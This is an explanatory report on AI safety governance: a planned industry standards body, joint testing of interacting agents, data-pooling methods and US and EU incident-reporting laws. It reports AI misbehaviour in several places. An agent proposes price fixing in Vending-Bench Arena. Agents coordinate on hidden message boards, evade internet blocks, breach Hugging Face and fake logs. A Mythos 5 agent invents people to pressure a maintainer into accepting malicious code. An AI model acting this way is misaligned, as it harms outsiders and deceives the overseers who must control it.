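Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. As of early December 2026, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch or a decision to drop the plan.

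SAFA is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and it answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. SAFA would have no such agency above it. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Without them, SAFA could ask a member to delay a dangerous release but might be unable to require it.

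The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 adds in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the heads of Meta and Nvidia had publicly opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

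李 also gives the fullest account of what SAFA would do. SAFA would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and decide who is qualified to audit the companies. None of these functions specifically involves testing models from different developers together, though third-party testing could include it.

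SAFA's founders have not decided whether it should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this work, but some of SAFA's planners doubt that it has enough resources. Some want to add to CAISI's tests, and the two bodies have yet to agree on who would do what. Whether SAFA tests models matters for interaction testing because an organisation with early access to unreleased models from all three companies could run them against one another without any company having to hand its model to a rival. If SAFA only writes standards and each developer hires its own auditor, each auditor may see only one unreleased model.

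SAFA's membership would also limit which harmful interactions it could find. 李 reports that the first round of evaluations would probably not include Meta and many developers of open models, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. If 20 models were in common use and SAFA's members made six of them, there would be 190 possible pairs. Of these, 15 would be between two members' models, 84 between a member's model and a non-member's, and 91 between two non-members' models. Testing only members' models against one another would cover about 8% of the pairs.

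SAFA could test another 84 pairs without the outsiders' agreement, because anyone can download an open model and many other models are available through public APIs. It would then cover just over half of the pairs. It could not make an outsider fix a problem, but it could warn deployers about using the two models together.

Some people in the industry worry that SAFA would make it harder for smaller competitors and open-model developers to influence the standards. 李 also cites someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier safety group founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This person doubted that such bodies necessarily solve the problem, since companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new organisation.

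### Who can require a joint test

Agreements between developers cover models, but deployers decide which tools, goals and instructions an agent has. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government's industry department, takes the deployer's perspective and examines who can prevent each kind of failure. It sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum shared governance that can be assumed among the interacting agents.

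| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation, which controls every agent | a company's internal system for processing claims |
| Federated governance | several organisations, which agree on rules for a shared environment | a marketplace in which many companies' agents trade |
| Open environments | no central authority | agents that deal with strangers on the open internet |

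Some remedies from earlier experiments, such as a safety lead that can change any file, are practical only when one organization governs the whole system. But a federated environment has advantages too. The two booksellers both sold through Amazon, and a price ceiling set by Amazon would have stopped their prices from climbing even if neither seller had thought of one.

In an open environment, nobody can impose such a ceiling on everyone. A deployer can still limit what its own agent is allowed to do, which is one approach Reid and colleagues consider. For example, a company could let its agent request prices from unknown sellers but require a person to approve any payment. If an agent has to deal with strangers more freely, it depends on rules and infrastructure that no single deployer controls.

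Reid and colleagues use the term *joint evaluation gap* for the lack of tests that cover several organisations' agents together. One way to close the gap is to require joint testing in a shared environment. This is most practical under federated governance, because the organisations already have common rules and can make a test a condition of entry. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not ask the Australian government to require such tests.

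Companies would have to repeat joint tests whenever they updated their agents. Suppose a marketplace has 40 agents, each from a different company. Testing every pair once would take 780 pair tests, each with many runs. If every company updates its agent six times a year and tests each update against the other 39 agents, that makes 240 × 39 = 9,360 pair tests a year. Each company would also have to keep its agent available for testing whenever another company's agent changed.

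Simulated counterparties are an easier but weaker alternative. A company can write a program to play the other side, or instruct a model to do so, without involving another organisation. In Anthropic's experiments, scripted sources were enough to show which models were gullible, but the escalating sabotage occurred only with live agents.

If a company uses its own agent's model to play the counterparty, the test is a form of self-play, which gave a misleading picture of DeepSeek's model in Lee's markets. A company would do better to simulate counterparties with several developers' models and check the simulation against a few live pairings. If the simulated seller never misleads the buyer but live sellers often do, a good result in the simulation is weak evidence that the buyer will do well with live sellers.

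### Test markets that already exist

A shared environment could be based on existing work. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, an open-source simulation in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants. The customer agents search for suitable businesses, exchange messages with them, compare their offers and pay. The researchers measured how much the customers gained compared with the best possible result, and whether dishonest businesses could manipulate them.

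Customer agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality. A tester who showed an agent all the offers at once would be less likely to notice this preference. In a real market, it would reward deployers for making their agents faster, even if customers ended up with worse meals.

Each agent connects to Magentic Marketplace as a separate program, so testers can use the simulation for cross-play by mixing models from several developers. A run in which one model plays every customer and business would show only how that model behaves among copies of itself.

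Vending-Bench Arena, from the testing company Andon Labs, is designed to test competition between models. Each agent runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, and it can email its competitors or trade with them. Each agent is scored on its own bank balance, so it has no direct reason to help the others. In one set of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed fixed prices to its competitors, which agreed and raised their own.

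Developers have included Vending-Bench Arena results in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks when they release it. This makes the arena the closest thing to cross-developer testing before deployment. A developer can test its new model against models that are already public, so no rival has to provide anything confidential. But the developer still decides whether to run the test and what to publish.

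A high balance also isn't evidence of good behaviour. An agent that organises a price-fixing scheme may earn more than one that competes honestly, just as the agents that cancelled other users' computing jobs often raised their group's score. The system card would need to describe how the agent made its money as well as how much.

It would also need to name the competitors. A model's results can depend heavily on its opponents, as in the Werewolves tournament, so a vending-machine agent could look more profitable, or less inclined to collude, because the developer chose different opponents. Two system cards are comparable only if the new models faced the same versions of the same competitors, with the same software.

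## Why AI companies withhold safety data, and how rivals in other fields pool theirs

Joint testing and incident reporting require companies to reveal information they usually keep private. AI companies have several reasons to refuse, some better documented than others. Airlines and the holders of US medical records had similar worries, but found ways to pool safety data without handing it to rivals.

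### Trade secrets, privacy, lawsuits and publicity

The record of a joint test can reveal how a company's agent works. In a simulated sale, the record might include the seller's instructions, the tools its agent uses and the lowest price it will accept. Unreleased models are even more sensitive, and OpenAI and Anthropic left them out of both their 2025 tests and their unfinished 2026 agreement. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why the 2025 tests excluded unreleased models, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

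Incident records also contain information about customers. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) lists data that could help AI companies catch organised copying of their models, including account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt without revealing it. But changing one word produces a different hash, so hashes are little use for studying a negotiation that went wrong, and investigators would need the messages themselves.

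A company may also worry that its own report will help someone sue or fine it. In litigation over the drug cerivastatin, the evidence against Bayer included the company's internal case counts. Governments sometimes offer protection to encourage reporting. According to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), a White House task force recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that report cybersecurity incidents voluntarily and in good faith. The recommendation would not stop customers from suing, and it does not cover failures outside cybersecurity, such as an agent mishandling a sale.

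Such protection can also expire. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks and utilities want Congress to extend until 2035 the liability protections for sharing information about cyber threats. A stopgap measure keeps them in force only until 11 December 2026.

The evidence that fear of bad publicity deters AI companies from sharing safety data is mostly indirect. Felstead lists damage to a company's reputation among the things that could deter cooperation. As with reports of problems with drugs, a high number of reported problems may only mean that a company has more users or searches more thoroughly, so the most careful company may look the worst.

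### Competition law and the argument over an exemption

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead explains that a joint decision to pause development is a hard case because it could look like an agreement to restrict output. By the same reasoning, two companies that test their agents together and publish the results take less legal risk than two that also agree to delay both releases until they fix a problem.

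Companies have little official guidance on which forms of cooperation between competitors are legal. According to the American Action Forum, US regulators withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026. The 2025 paper *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes Anthropic asking for guidance on what safety cooperation the law permits.

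Legal uncertainty seems to have limited some cooperation already. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect copying. But the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that because of competition law, its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect copying, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in April 2026 that his team discussed AI companies' information-sharing every day.

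In September 2026, Chris Lehane confirmed OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google and said the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver. Claims Journal reports that he cited the airline industry as a precedent. Amodei, by contrast, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver.

Three days after Lehane spoke, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The case concerns an alleged slowdown, not joint testing, and the allegations are unproven. Still, a cautious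 company lawyer might conclude that it is risky even to ask in public whether safety cooperation is legal.

Critics suspect that the companies want an exemption for other reasons. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration is similarly suspicious. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed out that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating releases, so they might be less wary of joint tests.

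A Just Security article argues that guidance would help but not be enough, because it doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law. The consumers' lawsuit, filed the following month, was private. The article was written by people who had helped develop a legislative proposal on the subject, so it is not neutral, but its argument has a precedent. In April 2014, US regulators said that competition law should not prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and in December 2015 Congress passed an explicit exemption.

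A U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a similar exemption for AI. Companies could exchange information or help each other test for listed risks, including weapons development, disruption of critical infrastructure and loss of human control over AI. They would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce those risks. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before agreeing to delay a release.

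This list would probably exclude many interaction harms. Agents helping one another evade human oversight might qualify, but agents overbooking restaurants or missing a patient's urgent appointment probably would not. The bill's protection for sharing information also does not permit exchanging price or cost information, so companies testing pricing agents together would be safer using invented costs and prices.

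The bill's prospects are uncertain. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. But Claims Journal wrote in September that Congress had a slim chance of passing any such proposal before the end of the year.

### When a safety test looks like copying

*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It lets a company copy some of a rival's abilities without access to the rival's internal parameters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competing ones. Bloomberg reports that the three companies' joint effort targets distillation that breaks their terms. The 2025 dispute that ended OpenAI's special access to Claude was also about terms of use.

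Large-scale testing can resemble distillation because both involve sending a model many organised requests and saving the replies. In the earlier example of a new seller and a new buyer, measuring the interaction reliably took 10,000 runs for each of four pairings. If the new seller uses a rival's model, that model takes part in two pairings, or 20,000 runs. At 20 replies per run, the tester would collect 400,000 replies. The rival could see the requests on its servers but not what the tester later did with the replies.

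The Senate bill's definition of unauthorised access includes systematic querying "designed to distill" a model's capabilities. This wording protects honest testers in principle because it depends on the purpose of the querying, but purpose is hard to verify. Fixing a problem found in testing could also bring a developer closer to distillation. Suppose its buying agent keeps accepting misleading offers from a rival's selling agent. The developer might want to train its agent on those conversations, which contain the rival model's outputs. The contract would need to specify whether this is allowed.

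Companies have commercial reasons to worry about distillation. Meserole testified that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. His figures don't show how much of the change distillation caused. The campaigns that Just Security describes involved Chinese companies gaining access by deception, not US rivals misusing an agreed safety test, so it is an inference that fear of distillation discourages joint tests.

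In October 2026, US lawmakers proposed federal guidance on preventing distillation. One sponsor said that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). The guidance could make joint testing easier if it gave safety testers an approved way to send large numbers of requests, or harder if it encouraged companies to block anyone who does.

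### Why a company can lose by reporting alone

Even if a company could solve its legal problems, it might prefer to let others do the reporting. Suppose two companies know about different harmful combinations of agents. Each report gives each company 2 points, because both can then avoid the combination, but the company that makes the report loses 3 points through lawsuits, bad publicity and lost secrets. The table shows each company's total.

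| | B reports | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A reports** | A: 1, B: 1 | A: −1, B: 2 |
| **A withholds** | A: 2, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If both companies report, each gains 4 points from the two reports and loses 3 by reporting, for a net gain of 1, which is better than the 0 each gets if neither reports. But, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, whatever one company does, the other does better by withholding (2 instead of 1 if the first reports, 0 instead of −1 if it doesn't), so both withhold.

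One solution is to reduce what A loses by reporting. If confidentiality cuts that loss from 3 points to 1, A gets 3 points by reporting when B reports and 1 when B does not. If A withholds, it gets only 2 points when B reports and 0 when B does not, so A should report in either case.

Another option is to share the results only with companies that contribute. If reporting takes the original 3 points from a company, A then gets 0 instead of 2 when it withholds and B reports, so it would rather report and get 1. But A still loses points if it reports and B does not, so the companies need a way to start reporting at the same time. These numbers are invented, and real companies would disagree about the burden and value of each report. But the example suggests that a company may withhold data even when it believes everyone would benefit from sharing.

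### Sentinel sends the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel system reduces the drawbacks of sharing data by leaving medical records where they are. A 2007 law required the FDA to create a system that could monitor drug risks using data on 100 million people. Sentinel now works with organisations, called data partners, that hold insurance claims and medical records.

1. Each partner converts its data into a common format, so that the same program can read prescriptions and diagnoses from every partner.
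2. Sentinel's Operations Center writes a query, which is a computer program that answers a particular question, and sends it to the partners over a secure network.
3. Each partner runs the program on its own data, behind its own firewall.
4. The partners return the results, usually as totals, and the Operations Center combines them for the FDA.

For example, suppose three partners find 40 cases of bleeding among 20,000 users of a drug, 15 among 10,000, and 65 among 30,000. The Operations Center can add these counts to get 120 cases among 60,000 users, or 2 per 1,000, without seeing anyone's medical record.

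Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* says that each partner controls who can access its data and sends only de-identified results. Slides by the Sentinel Coordinating Center (2015) add that partners control every use and transfer of their data. This control is an important protection for them, alongside the FDA's legal mandate to run the system. Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies* describes the output as "typically" in summary form, but seven analyses between 2018 and 2021 used a tool that produces lists of individual patients' histories.

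Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2023) reports that the system held more than 788 million person-years of data in 2021 (a person-year is one person's records for one year). The data came from more than 360 million patient identifiers, an average of about 2.2 years each. A patient who changes insurer may get a new identifier, so there are fewer patients than identifiers, and harms that take many years to appear may be difficult to trace.

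One Sentinel study examined whether three blood thinners, apixaban, dabigatran and rivaroxaban, cause severe uterine bleeding. It first counted cases and then compared groups of patients, adjusting for differences in who is likely to receive each drug. The study led to a label change for all oral blood thinners. Sentinel's tools can also count people who take two products at the same time, a number missing from voluntary reports about drug pairs.

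However, Sentinel often lacks the information it needs. Between 2016 and 2021, the FDA considered using Sentinel's main monitoring system for 330 safety concerns, each pairing one product with one possible harm. The system was insufficient for 197 (60%). Common reasons were missing clinical details, no reliable way to identify the harm in the records, and no link to other data. Until recently, the system also had trouble looking for harms that nobody had specified in advance. The figures are more convincing because they come from the organisation that runs Sentinel.

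AI companies could answer a similar query about how often their agents interacted with a particular model and how often something went wrong. They would first need a common format and a shared definition of a harmful run. The 2024 paper *Transparency, reproducibility, and replicability of pharmacoepidemiology studies in a distributed network environment* describes Sentinel's data quality checks as a separate step from converting the data.

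AI data would also be harder to combine than patient records. At any given time, most patients' records are in only one partner's database, but when agents from two companies interact, each company may hold only part of the evidence. For example, a buyer's records might show that the goods were wrong, while only the seller's records show that its agent had this information. Each company's totals would not reveal the connection unless both companies labelled the transaction the same way.

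### ASIAS gives the data to a third party

US airlines send their safety data to MITRE, an outside non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE operates the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry started in 2007. The FAA funds the programme.

1. Airlines and other participants voluntarily submit data from flight recorders and written safety reports.
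2. MITRE removes identifying details such as names and combines the data with other sources, including radar and weather records.
3. Analysts look for patterns, sometimes after a tip from someone in the industry.
4. Government and industry safety teams study the most important problems and develop voluntary measures to reduce them.

ASIAS says that participants own the data they submit and that no other participant can access it directly. MITRE handles the detailed data, while an airline sees its own results beside the group average. NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017) explains that MITRE's unusual position makes it a trusted third party. Agreements with participants restrict how anyone can use the information and protect intellectual property. ASIAS's principles also rule out using the data to punish anyone.

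The programme has grown well beyond the large airlines. *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* (Mark) reports that it included 47 airlines, 88 business aviation operators and 12 universities after 11 years. MITRE later reported more than 165 partners in general aviation, which includes business jets and small private aircraft. According to *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015), business operators' willingness to join grew out of work on pooling flight data that began about 15 years earlier.

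An airline can use comparisons from ASIAS, a program for sharing aviation safety data, to see where its experience is unusual. *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)* lists comparisons of unstable landing approaches, collision-avoidance alerts, and warnings that an aircraft is too close to the ground. An airline with six unstable approaches per 1,000 landings might think this normal until it learned that the average was three. It could then look for the cause without telling its rivals about the problem.

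It is harder to show how many accidents ASIAS has prevented. ASIAS started in 2007, so it can't explain most of the 83% fall in the risk of death in US commercial aviation that MITRE (2021) reports between 1998 and 2008. MITRE attributes the fall partly to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a broader programme that began earlier, but also quotes a former FAA head who credits ASIAS with contributing to the country's safety record. ASIAS shares its comparisons through a portal for participants, which makes them difficult to check independently.

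A trusted third party can help even direct competitors pool data. MITRE describes a partnership, launched in 2012 and based on ASIAS, in which private health insurers and government agencies pool data to detect fraud. For AI companies, a third party could hold the messages from both sides of a failed interaction, which would solve the problem of split records. But it would also hold every participant's secrets, so a leak could harm them all.

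### Adding private numbers without a third party

With *secure multi-party computation*, companies can calculate a joint result without giving anyone their private data. Suppose companies A, B and C had 12, 7 and 20 harmful incidents last month. They want to know the total, but none will reveal its own number.

Each company splits its number into three shares. Company A, whose number is 12, chooses two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 417 and 268, and then a third, 327, that brings the total to 1,012. The companies agree to use only the last three digits of the sum, so these shares represent 12. A keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to C. B and C do the same with their own numbers.

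| | Incidents | Share held by A | Share held by B | Share held by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 12 | 417 | 268 | 327 |
| From B | 7 | 905 | 631 | 471 |
| From C | 20 | 154 | 382 | 484 |
| Sum, last three digits | | 476 | 281 | 282 |

Each company adds the shares it holds and publishes only the last three digits of the sum. The published numbers, 476, 281 and 282, add up to 1,039, and the last three digits give the total of 39 incidents. Company A has seen one of B's shares, 905, but can't infer B's 7 incidents from it because the share is random. The companies can repeat the procedure to total their agents' runs. If that total is 13,000, the joint rate is 39 ÷ 13,000, or 3 incidents per 1,000 runs.

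The method hides each company's number, but participants can still work some things out from the total. If A had 12 of the 39 incidents, it learns that B and C had 27 between them. If A and C share their numbers, they can subtract both from 39 to find B's. An average over 47 airlines hides each airline's number fairly well, but a total for three AI companies hides much less. Repeating the calculation can also reveal a company's number. If a fourth company joins and the total for the same month rises to 45, everyone who sees both totals can tell that the new company had 6 incidents.

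A total also can't explain why an incident happened, and it means little if the companies count different things as incidents. The calculation doesn't remove the legal risks either, since competitors can break competition law even if they share only a result and not the data behind it.

The calculation also cannot check that the inputs are true. If B enters 0 instead of 7, the total falls to 32 and nothing in the arithmetic reveals the error. More elaborate versions can detect a company that breaks the rules of the calculation, but they cannot detect a false number entered by a company that otherwise follows them. Detecting it requires comparing the number with B's own records, with either B's permission or a legal power to inspect them.

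## What AI incident laws require companies to report

Companies that won't share safety data voluntarily may still have to report some incidents by law. California has required AI developers to do this since January 2026, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union imposes a similar duty. The two American laws cover little except extreme harm, and California's did not apply to the best-known case of AI agents working together against their developer's wishes.

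### The 2026 incidents

In May 2026, during training at OpenAI, agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving one another messages on an internal server. They shared answers and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI had blocked for many of them. In July, OpenAI tested its agents' hacking skills on problems that some of them could not solve. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. A few refused to take part. One agent stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

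Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its investigators made the connection to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. The agents had also broken into an application run by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. OpenAI's post doesn't say whether anyone told that customer.

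OpenAI could have acted sooner. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of what that team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings.

The second incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. On 28 July, it noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents acted against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure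 its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents used accounts it had left behind.

AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August, the date Anderson gives. It had already told GitHub, where the agents had been active, and worked with GitHub to notify the users the agents had contacted. It also contacted other affected parties and found no evidence of real-world harm.

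In September, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* described about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe OpenAI had already discovered the posts.

OpenAI and AISI had both switched off some safeguards for their tests, so these incidents are weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would behave this way. They also don't show agents from different developers working together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models, both from OpenAI. AISI tested models from more than one developer and does not name the model behind the agents that reused the accounts, though Anderson attributes the coordination to copies of Mythos 5.

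### What California's law covers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is meant to give the government evidence about AI risks while leaving developers to decide how to manage them, and New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*). SB 53 requires reports from "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A bank or shop that only uses such a model has no duty under this law.

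The text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident".

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), and this leads to death or injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
3. A loss of control over a frontier model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

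A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

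A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It doesn't have to cover which other models or agents took part. A report on a drug reaction, by contrast, lists the other drugs the patient took. An official could therefore receive two reports about the same encounter without realising it.

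The public can't obtain the reports through California's public records law. From 2027, the office must send the governor and legislature an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes identifying details.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify

At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are a little less certain. They agree that the first three categories don't apply, because the breach caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar loss. The fourth, deceiving the developer, applies only if the breach meets all of several conditions.

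The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research organisation METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This makes the case for deception stronger than it was at the hearing.

The breach also probably meets the condition about tests. It happened during a test, but OpenAI designed that test to measure hacking skills, not to see whether agents would deceive the company or attack an outsider.

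The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities make the possible consequences of its actions somewhat more serious, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. But OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and said today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. A developer could read the condition either way, a weakness in a rule that relies on developers to decide what to report.

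The AISI incident fits the law even less well. The Mythos 5 agent deceived a software maintainer, but the fourth category covers only deception of the developer. AISI doesn't train frontier models, so any duty to report would have fallen on Anthropic, which wasn't running the test.

OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert of 19 July, well within California's 15-day deadline. But it did so voluntarily and chose how much to reveal. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's permission and agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

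Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a developer may have no duty to report an incident until it knows whether the incident involved deception or increased the risk, although reporting is meant to help people find this out. They would require reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures even when nobody is hurt. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but it only weakly justifies one that excludes an attack by 700 agents on another company.

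Another part of the law might have brought some of this to the state's attention. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But the assessments are the company's own, and a company that had not recognised the danger of its agents' messages would have had little to say about them.

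### New York's version

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its reporting duty does not yet apply. Its definitions match California's four categories almost word for word. Arnold and Llerena say Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition. An incident that falls outside California's law for lack of harm will therefore probably fall outside the other two as well.

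The main difference is the deadline. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that it has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second trigger makes it harder for a company to delay a report by putting off its decision. New York also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

In New York, reports go to a state office and are exempt from public records requests. The office must start producing annual summaries in 2028, a year later than in California. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the state opened a portal where large developers can register. If a large developer fails to report an incident, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million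 for each later one.

### The European Union's broader definition

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident much more broadly. Under Article 3, it is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
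- serious harm to property or the environment

The Act sets no minimum sum for property damage and doesn't require the system to have done anything that would be a crime.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. A separate reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but an agent that buys ordinary goods would not normally count as high-risk.

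The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Companies that sign it promise to file a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must report if they have good reason to suspect that their model was a cause. Signing is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 also applies to companies that don't sign.

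The EU's five-day category seems to fit the Hugging Face breach better than anything in the American laws. But the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally, and the EU duties apply to companies that put models on the European market, so a lawyer could argue that they don't cover an unreleased research model.

The table compares the three sets of rules.

| | California | New York | European Union |
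|---|---|---|---|
| Duty applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who reports | developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ calculations | the same | developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Property loss that counts | over $1 billion, with listed conduct | the same | "serious harm", with no fixed sum |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
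| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | state office that runs the Act | AI Office |
| What becomes public | annual anonymous summary from 2027 | annual anonymous summary from 2028 | no general duty to publish reports |

### No federal duty, and proposals in California

Mission Local noted after the Hugging Face breach that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. California and New York have prepared for one, and each can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own. A developer that follows the federal rule would meet the state's requirement, but would still have to send New York a copy of each report filed under New York's designation.

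California may widen its own law first. OpenAI asked it to do so after the breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations, which were announced on 18 November and are not yet law, include broader incident reporting, independent testing at every stage, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

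### A loss that two agents cause together

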